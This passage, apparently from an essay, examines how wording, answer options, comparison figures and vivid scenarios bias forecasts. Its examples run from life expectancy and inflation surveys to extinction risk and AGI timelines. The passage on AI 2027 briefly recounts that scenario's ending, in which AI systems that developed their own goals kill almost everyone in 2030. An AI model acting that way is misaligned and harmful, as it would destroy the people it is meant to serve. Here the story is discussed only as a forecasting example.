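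The wording seems to affect what people think about. In one experiment, respondents listed their thoughts while judging either their chance of living to 85 or their chance of dying by then. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Life Expectancy Predictions*, those asked about living to 85 had more thoughts about living and fewer about dying. Their thoughts about being alive at 85 were also more positive, and this raised the probability they gave.

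Payne's respondents gave chances of living and dying that added up to more than 100%. Support theory predicts that they will add up to 100%, as they did for the farmer with the heart attack. One way to repair the theory is to let support depend on which outcome we ask about. Suppose a woman's support is 6 for being alive at 85 and 4 for being dead when we ask about living, but 5 for each when we ask about dying. She will report a 60% chance of living or a 50% chance of dying, which add up to 110%. People may also find more to think about when the life is their own.

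Teppa, Thorp and Bateman (2015), in *Family, friends and framing*, repeated the comparison with about 2,000 people in each of the Netherlands and Australia. Respondents rated their chances of reaching ages from 75 to 100, and those given the live-to wording were again more optimistic. The wording had a much larger effect than telling people how long others of their age, or their own parents and grandparents, tended to live.

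Teppa and colleagues also asked respondents for the age they were equally likely to die before or after, and for the ages they were 90% sure of reaching and 90% sure of not reaching. Australians again gave later median ages with the live-to wording. Among the Dutch, the difference in medians almost disappeared, though the die-by wording produced wider ranges. The effect depends on who answers and which estimate they are asked for. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, which used both wordings in India, reports that some earlier studies of survival and mortality questions found no significant effect and others found a small one.

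### A bias that changes direction

Comerford and Robinson suspected that people rarely estimate their life span by working through a series of probabilities. In their first study, they randomly assigned British adults to one of four versions of the question and analyzed 417 responses. Some people gave their chance of living to 65, 75, 85 and 95, or of dying by those ages, and the researchers fitted a curve to find the age by which death was 50% likely. Others completed either "I expect to live to age ____" or "I expect to die by age ____".

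When people gave probabilities, the die-by wording lowered their estimated life expectancy by about seven years (six according to the abstract), much as Payne and colleagues had found. When they gave a single age, it raised the estimate by about three years. Comerford and Robinson then asked a representative British sample of 1,086 people one of the two single-age questions. The die-by average was again higher, at 83.5 against 81.7.

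Comerford and Robinson have a partial explanation for the first result. If a man adds five percentage points to every probability he reports, and he thinks he has a 15% chance of being alive at 95, he will say 20%. Asked about dying by 95, he will say 90% instead of 85%, which leaves only a 10% chance of being alive. Not every bias in reporting probabilities would have this effect, though Comerford and Robinson think it would. A pull towards 50% that is equally strong from both sides might turn 15% into 25% and 85% into 75%, which are consistent because they still add up to 100%.

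Comerford and Robinson's data contain errors that depend on the wording. Of the 21 people who treated reaching 65 as certain, 18 answered 100% to the live-to question and three answered 0% to the die-by question. Another 28 people gave themselves a better chance of being alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of them had the die-by wording. Comerford and Robinson had to exclude all 28, so the two groups they compared were no longer quite the random halves they started with.

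They did not expect the reversal and cannot say what causes it. A reviewer suggested that "live to" makes people look for ages they can confidently include in their lives, while "die by" makes them look for ages they can rule out. Borderline ages would then count only under "die by". A simpler explanation may be that the two phrases refer to opposite ends of a range. A woman who thinks she will die between 80 and 90 can sensibly expect to live to 80 and to die by 90.

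People's stated life expectancy depends on whether they are asked for probabilities or a single age, even when the live-to or die-by wording stays the same. In *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016) found that a representative Dutch sample's survival probabilities implied a life expectancy of 83.6, while their direct estimates gave 80.2.

For these reasons, a standard correction is risky. The table below uses the approximate gaps from Comerford and Robinson's first study, with 75 as an illustrative starting point for the die-by probabilities.

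| What people give | Live-to wording | Die-by wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chances at several ages | 82 | 75 |
| A single age | 81 | 84 |

An analyst who knows only the first row might decide that die-by answers are seven years too low and add seven years to each. That removes the gap in the first row, but in the second it raises the die-by answer from 84 to 91 and widens the gap from three years to ten. Even in the first row, the correction only makes the die-by answers match the live-to ones, and other evidence is needed to show that the live-to answers are more accurate. Life spans can be checked against mortality tables, but there is no such table for the arrival of HLMI. Teppa and colleagues report that people typically underestimate their own life spans by four or five years, which favors the longer answers.

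Someone adjusting ESPAI's dates for their arrival wording would be in a worse position than this analyst. If AI forecasts followed the first row, asking for the chance that HLMI still doesn't exist in 2050 would produce later dates. If people named a single year and followed the second row, asking how long the world will remain without HLMI would produce earlier dates. Forecasts might follow neither pattern, since the thoughts that make people optimistic about their own survival have no obvious counterpart in a forecast about machines. Finding the size and direction of any correction would require an experiment with the same event, format and kind of respondent.

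## How do answer options and comparison figures pull the numbers?

A surveyor can change the date people expect for an event by changing the answer options, even if she describes the event in the same way. Suppose she asks when human-level AI will arrive and offers four periods: before 2030, 2030–2039, 2040–2059, and "2060 or later, or never". She could instead split the first period into 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029. Both lists cover the same futures, so respondents should give the years before 2030 the same total probability either way, but they tend to give them more when each year is listed separately.

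This is an example of partition dependence, the tendency of judged probabilities to depend on how the questioner divides the possible answers into categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split across the categories. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, an "ignorance prior", and then adjust for what they know about the differences between categories, usually by too little. Decision analysts often choose the categories themselves, so they can influence the answers without meaning to.

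Unpacking can also raise a probability by lengthening a list, but it does so by reminding people of evidence they had overlooked. The label "2028" is unlikely to remind an AI researcher of anything, but on Fox and Clemen's account her probability for the early years will still rise, because those years now make up four of the seven categories.

### Equal shares in a timeline

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a weighted mix of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. If she believes that an event has probability p, and the event takes up k of the n options, she reports

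(1 − w)p + w(k/n)

where w is the weight she gives to equal shares. For illustration, let w be 30%. If she believes there is a 20% chance of human-level AI before 2030, and "before 2030" is one of four options, she reports 14% + 7.5%, or about 22%. If the surveyor splits it into four single years among seven options, the four answers add up to 14% + 17.1%, or about 31%. It makes no difference how she divides her 20% among the four years.

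The table applies the formula to a complete timeline. In the last column, the surveyor keeps the options for the early years unchanged and splits the final option into 2060–2079, 2080–2099, "2100 or later" and "never".

| Period | Belief | Reported, four options | Reported, early years split | Reported, late years split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| 2030–2039 | 30% | 28.5% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
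| 2040–2059 | 20% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 30% | 28.5% | 25.3% | 38.1% |
| Median date | End of 2039 | End of 2039 | Mid-2037 | Early 2047 |

Two surveyors could therefore each offer the same person seven options and get medians almost ten years apart, even though her beliefs never changed. If the four years were split into 48 months, her total for "before 2030" would rise to 42%. It could never go above 44%, because an equal split across the options has a weight of only 30% in her answer.

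A fixed-years question gives her no list, but she may still think of two options, "by this date" and "later". If w is 30%, she reports 0.7p + 15%. The Bayesian sampler, with five imagined cases and a correction of one, gives almost the same result, 0.71p + 14%. A surveyor who sees only average answers can't tell whether people started from equal shares or imagined a few cases.

The answers to ESPAI's fixed-years question suggest that a w of 30% is too high for AI researchers, at least if they think in two options. The formula would then give at least 15% for any date, but the median answer for HLMI within ten years was 10%, so w can be at most about 20%. The researchers may instead have thought of the four periods that the dates create. In that case, w could still be 30%, with equal shares accounting for 7.5 points of the 10% and a real belief of about 4%.

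Partition dependence may partly explain the Stanford doctors' estimates. The conditions that "none of the above" covered on the short list received 50% when they were one option of three and 69% when they were four options of six. A weight of 57% on equal shares would produce that rise. But gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, which would require a weight of 90%, so no single weight fits both changes. With only about thirty doctors in each group, chance could explain some of the mismatch, but the names of the diagnoses probably affected the estimates too.

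### Surveys about inflation

Central banks and economists often ask people for a probability distribution over next year's inflation. They typically show a row of ranges, such as 2% to 4%, and ask respondents to divide 100% among them. *Measuring inflation expectations* (Becker, Dürsch and Eife, 2026) reports two large experiments, one in the United States and one in Germany, that varied these ranges. Shifting the scale shifted people's forecasts with it, and compressing or expanding the scale made the forecasts narrower or wider. The paper estimates that on the scale most central banks use, these effects can change the average forecast, people's uncertainty and the disagreement between them by several percentage points.

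In an early draft of the study, changing the center of the scale moved the average forecast from −0.32% to 8.21%. Doubling the width of the scale raised the average standard deviation of a person's forecast from 3.08 to 6.08 percentage points. If people had ignored the numbers and put the same probabilities in the same positions on both scales, the standard deviation would have doubled exactly, to 6.16. On average, respondents seem to have answered almost entirely by position.

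Respondents may have had a sensible reason for following the scale. Someone who doesn't follow inflation could assume that the surveyor knows the subject and has put the most plausible figures in the middle. That respondent would be treating the scale as evidence, rather than starting with equal shares for each option and adjusting too little. Either way, the resulting forecast largely reflects the surveyor's choice of figures. Becker and colleagues warn that the scale can also produce spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

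Another method is to let people name their own outcomes and give each one a probability. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* compares this method with fixed ranges in a large survey of American households. The same people gave different distributions for inflation under the two methods, and the difference was smaller for unemployment.

Few households thought of falling prices when they named their own outcomes, but many gave falling prices some probability when the ranges included them. A pull toward equal shares could easily cause this. If a scale has five ranges for rising prices and five for falling ones, and the weight w on equal shares is 30%, a woman who is certain that prices will rise still reports a 15% chance that they will fall. Households that chose their own outcomes also tended to name figures outside the ranges on the standard scale, so the scale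 left out some outcomes that people took seriously.

A survey about dates has the same difficulty at its far end. If the last option is "after 2060", an answer there could mean 2061, 2300 or never. The surveyor can add later periods, but then the new answers can't be compared with those from earlier rounds. Keeping the same options also causes trouble, because their meaning changes as time passes. "Before 2030" covers more than three years in October 2026 and a single day on December 31, 2029. On that day, a respondent who follows the formula with four options would report 7.5% for that option even if she were sure that nothing would happen before midnight.

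A list of options can influence even people who pick only one answer. If a poll offers fourteen probabilities below 10% and two above 90%, respondents may assume that most answers fall below 10%. Similarly, a poll on AI timelines that lists every year to 2035 and then only 2050 and 2100 may lead respondents to favor early dates.

### Five percent, or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind in the field comes from a survey about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduced the results of a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers made long-range forecasts. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

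In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute asked for the chance in the form "1 in X" and showed ten examples for comparison. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

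Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the 5% amounts to a hazard rate of about 1 in 1,500 a year and the 1 in 15 million to about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, which are too far apart for anyone to plan sensibly for both.

The institute changed both the number format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The format alone could matter because people usually see percentages in forecasts of elections or rain, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and see "1 in a million" in talk of lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 5% in one format and odds of one in several million in the other. Tiny percentages are also awkward to write, since 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%. But this awkwardness can't fully explain the high answers, because at least half of people wrote 5% or more when they could have written 1%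 or 0%.

People are known to misread "1 in X" figures. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is more than 500. It recommends giving the same risk in several formats, such as a percentage and a number of people out of 100. This mistake might distort some answers, but it's hard to see how it could lower a median by a factor of 750,000.

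The examples could have a stronger effect. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate, and respondents had just seen several very large values of X. The examples also changed the task from naming a number to placing extinction among other events. Anyone who thought extinction was less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president had to choose an X above 10 million. In the original survey, a person who answered 5% may never have noticed she was implying that extinction by 2100 is 15,000 times as likely as her own death by lightning.

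This could mean that the comparisons corrected a careless answer. They could also have introduced a new error, because the institute had to choose which comparisons to show. A list of more ordinary risks, such as rolling a five with a fair die or dying in a car accident, might have produced much higher answers. To separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the answer format, the institute could randomly assign people to four groups that answer either in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without comparisons. If the comparisons were responsible for the low answers, the two groups that saw them should give similarly low answers.

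Members of the public may be easier to influence than the tournament's participants. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, because they are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If the new format and examples lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

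In the discussion under Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's LEAP report, described the extinction result as a problem of measuring very low probabilities. Murphy distinguished this from framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased. If that is right, the result has little bearing on the middle of a timeline, where 50% and "1 in 2" are both familiar. It matters more when forecasters estimate the chance of an unprecedented event next year, which some will put at 1% and others at one in a million.

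### Three scenarios for 2030

Bouchard's post was mainly about a LEAP question from 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the question was which would best match reality. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and shortens years of research to days or weeks. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help.

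Bouchard objected that the slow scenario already describes something close to AGI, and that the question had no option for less progress. A panelist who expected AI to stall might take the slow scenario as the lowest reasonable forecast and adjust her own forecast upwards. Bouchard would have made stagnation or modest improvement the lowest scenario.

As evidence that LEAP's slow scenario was hard to reach, Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. But Metaculus asked about a more capable robot than the one in the scenario, which needs a consistent environment and some human guidance, so the later date doesn't show that the scenario's robot is unlikely by 2030. Murphy reported that some people disagreed with Bouchard about the whole scenario and thought AI had already reached it.

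The main reply was that panelists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. According to the instructions, people might disagree with the descriptions, or expect fast progress in some areas and slow progress in others. Murphy thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The survey also had many other questions, some of which allowed very low forecasts. A longer list of scenarios would have taken more time to read, which can also lower the quality of answers.

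The reply shows that the question had a correct answer for someone who expected AI to stall. It doesn't address anchoring, which can affect even people who understand the question. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, noted that the experts' average figure for slow progress was only 28%, and took this as a sign that most of them did not find the slow scenario wildly off as a minimum. Bouchard answered that the framing could equally have produced the low figure, and that if the figure had been 95%, someone could have argued that respondents had seen through the framing. Bouchard is right that answers to only one version of a question can't show whether its framing biased them.

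The formula for equal shares gives a rough estimate of a fourth option's effect. The experts' average figures were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. If equal shares had a weight of 30%, the 28% would reflect a belief of about 26%. Adding "less than slow" as a separate option would raise the slow end from 28% to 33% across two categories, and rapid progress would fall from 23% to about 21%. The change is modest because it includes only the effect of the number of categories. A fourth option could make a much larger difference if the slow scenario also changed what panelists thought was normal.

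Murphy said that LEAP would test the effects of framing and of the setting in which people answer, and that the institute would share more later. For this question, the obvious test is to give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. A second test could replace the labels "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" with neutral ones, to check one commenter's claim that calling the lowest scenario "slow" influences how people think about current AI.

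### A share of votes is not a probability

The same question had a separate problem that better scenarios would not have fixed. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Its report nevertheless said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Suppose she expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it if not. Her average expected share is

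p·a + (1 − p)·b

| Her belief in rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 23% | 90% | 10% | 28% |
| 23% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 23% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5% | 85% | 20% | 23% |

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" equals her own probability of rapid progress if she thinks the panel will be unanimous and correct. Otherwise the two match only if the votes she expects "rapid" to gain by mistake happen to balance the ones she expects it to lose. An expert who answers 23% could believe that rapid progress has a 23% chance or a 5% chance, depending on how accurately she expects her colleagues to vote.

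Even her expected share may not be her best answer, because the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 85% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If the penalty is the squared error, her best answer is the mean, which is her expected share of 35%. If the penalty is the absolute error, her best answer is the median, 20%, because she gives that share a 77% chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal says that LEAP used squared error, gives a similar example, and doubts that people would do such calculations in the middle of a long survey.

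The scoring rule also resolves a puzzle Bouchard raised about volcanoes. If volcanologists in 2050 will all agree on whether Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted, what share of them should we expect to say it has? Bouchard thought that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who gives it 49% should answer 0%. That is correct if the penalty is the absolute error. With squared error, the best answers are 51% and 49%, so an analyst could read the probabilities directly from them. Respondents who don't know the rule can't know which answer to give.

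titotal found a further confusion in the report. A footnote described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which is different again. An expert might be 95% sure that "rapid" will be the most common choice and still expect it to get only 40% of the votes. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said that he had misread the question in this way.

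The institute corrected its wording after the criticism. *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge the world closest to the rapid scenario and 28% to judge it closest to the slow one.

People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute asked about the panel's votes, which it can count and use to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, another member of the institute's team, gave the example of a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. His forecast of his colleagues' votes could still be informative, and the institute could reward him for getting it right. Karger also noted that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error, in one question out of 18, did not invalidate the rest.

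A forecast of votes mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, and you can't separate the two from one number. titotal recommends asking the respondent first for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that will agree with her if she is right. The institute could score her answers about the panel, and her first answer would show what she believes about AI.

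The corrected report describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell what each panelist meant. Some of the answers behind the 23% may be forecasts of votes, while others may be probabilities of rapid progress or probabilities that "rapid" would win the vote. To use the figure as the chance of very advanced AI by the end of 2030, a reader would need to know how many answers were of each kind.

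## How do vivid scenarios and memorable dates distort a timeline?

The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panelists three descriptions of 2030 to compare. Someone who forecasts a date without such descriptions has to think of the possible futures herself, and some come to mind much more easily than others.

Availability means judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Availability* (1973) by reading people a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex appeared more often, 80 of 99 people chose the one with the famous names, although it had fewer.

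Ease of recall is usually a good cue to how common something is, since we tend to remember common things more easily than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes a case easy to recall, such as fame, a recent news story or a good film. For an event without precedent, a forecaster can only go by how easily she imagines it.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll tested whether merely imagining an event changes how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a college football team having a good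 season thought it more likely to be invited to a major end-of-season game than people who imagined a bad season did. Neither group had learned anything about the candidates or the team, so these are salience effects.

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found the same pattern when people had to explain an outcome. He argued that both tasks make people temporarily assume the outcome is true. They then notice how well it fits what they know and give the alternatives less attention.

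Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness. Students who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

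Vivid scenarios should therefore pull a timeline towards the dates they describe. A forecaster can picture a company announcing human-level AI in 2028 more easily than in 2063, because she knows today's companies and products. This favors early dates, but someone who tries and fails to imagine AGI may push it into the distant future.

### A flood, and a flood with a cause

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in Canada about the probabilities of several events in the following year. Some estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports geometric mean estimates of 2.2% for the flood from any cause and 3.1% for the flood from an earthquake.

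Every flood of the second kind is also one of the first, so the second can't be more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. No student committed it here, because none saw both descriptions, but the two groups' averages can't both be right.

Professional forecasters gave similar answers. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

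The extra detail gives the reader a cause that connects the events. Better connections make a story more convincing, but each added step is another part that could turn out to be false.

The event at the end of a story can be much more likely than the whole story, because it can happen in other ways. People can make the opposite mistake by finding one implausible detail and deciding that the event won't happen. A reader who doubts that an earthquake could cause such a flood should greatly lower her estimate for a flood caused by an earthquake, but only slightly lower her estimate for a flood from any cause.

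### Predicted and actual completion dates

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. They also asked how long the students would need if everything went as well as possible, or as badly as possible.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Students' prediction | 33.9 |
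| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of students finished their theses by the date they had predicted, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case prediction. This is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer.

In *It's About Time* (1995), the same researchers asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project, which amounts to a fixed-probabilities question.

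| Date the student named | Share who should finish by then | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date | 50% | 13% |
| 75% date | 75% | 19% |
| 99% date | 99% | 45% |

If the students had been well calibrated, one in a hundred would have missed the date they were 99% sure of meeting, but more than half did. Allowing for uncertainty hardly helped, because the range of dates they gave was too early.

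When Buehler and colleagues had participants think aloud while predicting how long a task would take, the participants mostly thought about how they would do it and rarely about how long earlier tasks had taken. A plan is easy to bring to mind because it is a single sequence of steps. There are many possible delays, each of them unlikely. A student has no particular reason to expect a broken laptop, a sick supervisor or a missing book, so she leaves all of them out of her estimate.

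This omission biases the total even if she judges every stage sensibly. Suppose a thesis has five stages, and each independently has a 70% chance of taking one week and a 30% chance of taking three. Each stage will most likely take one week, so the obvious plan takes five weeks. But all five stages go to plan only 17% of the time. The most likely total is seven weeks, which is also the median, and the mean is eight.

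In another of the 1994 experiments, students who only recalled earlier assignments before predicting when they would finish a new one were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to use those memories to describe how the new assignment could plausibly be finished at their usual time. Without that step, students could dismiss each past delay as the result of unusual circumstances.

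Imagining setbacks worked no better. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants wrote out ways a task could go wrong. Their predictions barely changed, because they found these stories implausible. This seems to conflict with Carroll's results, but his participants imagined outcomes that were easy to believe. Someone who already likes her plan may find its failure as hard to imagine as the students found the inflamed liver.

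These results don't imply that forecasts of AGI are too early. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but overestimated other people's, partly because observers paid more attention to past performance. An engineer at an AI company who predicts when her own team will finish its next system is like a student predicting her own completion time. A professor who predicts what the whole industry will achieve is more like an observer, and could predict too late a date.

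### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows AI development month by month. In the story, AI systems learn to automate coding in early 2027 and then speed up AI research. About a year later, they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, they kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, the leading company slows down and switches to a safer design.

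The title year was the mode of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. It had also been his median when work on the scenario began. After his median moved later, the team kept the year partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it "would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would go more slowly.

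Many people instead took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. On January 27, 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead tried to correct this impression in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table below gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AGI, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

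| | Mode, April 2025 | Median, April 2025 | Mode, January 2026 | Median, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2027 or close to it | 2031 | 2028 | January 2035 |

Lifland's mode for April 2025 is approximate. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he recalled that practically the whole team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

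By January 2026, Lifland's most likely year for AGI was earlier than Kokotajlo's, but his median was four years later because his distribution has a longer tail. He expects spending on computer chips and the number of AI researchers to grow much more slowly in the 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take a long time. A title based on Lifland's most likely year would have sounded more urgent than one based on Kokotajlo's, even though Lifland's forecast was more cautious.

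Newspapers that reported the group's new forecasts as a delay often compared a mode with a median. If we treat each bare year as its midpoint, as the clarification does, the gap between the 2027 in the title and Kokotajlo's new median is about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half years and his mode by two. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo results that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

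Even the clarification confused one reader, who asked how the authors could expect AGI before a superhuman coder, a less demanding milestone. The reader had compared the most likely years for AGI (2029 and 2028) with the median years for the coder (2030 and 2033), and AI Futures Project explained the difference in a reply.

Medians for successive steps can mislead in a similar way. Lifland told AXRP that his median was about 2032 for full automation of coding and about 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. With long-tailed distributions, the gap between two medians can differ a lot from the median gap, so subtracting one date from the other doesn't show how quickly he expects AGI to follow.

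These forecasts have continued to change, and the group published new ones in April 2026. In the interview, recorded some months before its release in August, Lifland said that both men's modes were still around 2028 or 2029, and that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

People can favor a year because it is round, even if no famous title has made it memorable. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave median dates for subjective experience in AI of 2030, 2050 and 2100, all round years. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the dates simply reflected people's beliefs. Rounding a 50% date from 2044 to 2050 moves it by only six years, but the gap between 2050 and 2100 is so large that rounding a 90% date could move it by decades.

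### What the detail adds, and what it costs

A detailed scenario gives readers something to check sooner than a bare median does. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten compared it with events and found it mostly right. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. In February 2026, AI Futures Project published a post grading *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025.

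The authors also discovered some of their own assumptions by writing the story. They tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months. According to Lifland, they could not find one that seemed realistic, because it required more cooperation between governments than they found believable. Critics also challenged the numerical forecasts published with the story, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model behind those forecasts.

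This much detail makes the particular story very unlikely. Lifland gave the goals that the AI systems develop in the scenario a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If the year has a 20% chance and the goals have a 15% chance, and the two are independent, the combination has a 3% chance. Further details, such as spies and treaties, lower it more. The authors knew this when they chose the level of detail, and they added the second ending partly so that readers wouldn't think they were more confident than they were.

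Choosing the most likely event at every step also makes a story too smooth. Lifland's example is a shocking event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely outcome in any month is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always picks that outcome will never include it. But over the 30 months from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%. Lifland thinks the scenario probably needed more shocks, though each one would have given critics an improbable detail to attack. Shocks also affect the date of AGI. A war or a new law can delay it by many years, but even a lucky breakthrough can't bring it forward by more than the time that remains.

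Lifland said that the team chose a story partly because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write one if people are ignoring a real possibility, but it also describes how a salience effect works. On the sampling account, a forecaster imagines a handful of futures and counts them. Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and then reads the scenario. If it now always takes one of the five places in her sample, and the other four still reflect her belief, her average estimate rises to (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5, or 28%, even if nothing in the scenario changed her mind about the evidence.

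Lifland thinks many readers updated in the right direction by accepting that AGI could come soon, though 2027 itself drew more attention than the team had expected. He had also hoped other people would write more alternative scenarios. A few equally detailed stories set in 2032 or 2050 would have helped, because they would have made later dates just as easy to imagine.

### If you will be persuaded later, be persuaded now

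The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the opposite problem, in which an event seems unlikely because it isn't yet vivid. In an essay from the months after GPT-4's release, he recalled that he could picture nuclear war as flames and ruined cities, but could picture almost nothing when he tried to imagine AI killing people. He accepted the arguments but still didn't feel worried. His gut feeling changed after he used the new systems, although they were about as good as he had expected.

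His argument is about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, but it applies to any probability, including the chance of AGI by a given date. Imagine you think there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6 in his example, will be frighteningly capable. If you saw such a model, you would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Your probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

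But today the frightening model is hypothetical, and you might guess that you would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% after seeing it. That gives an overall probability of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. If you will actually say 50%, someone could exploit your mistake. You would agree now that, if the model appears, you will sell them a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because you expect the ticket to be worth $20 then. When the model appears, you will think the ticket is worth $50.

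Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% estimate that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied that if he faced such systems, he would on average give a catastrophe only an 8% chance. He expected to be much more afraid than that, so he decided that 5% was too low.

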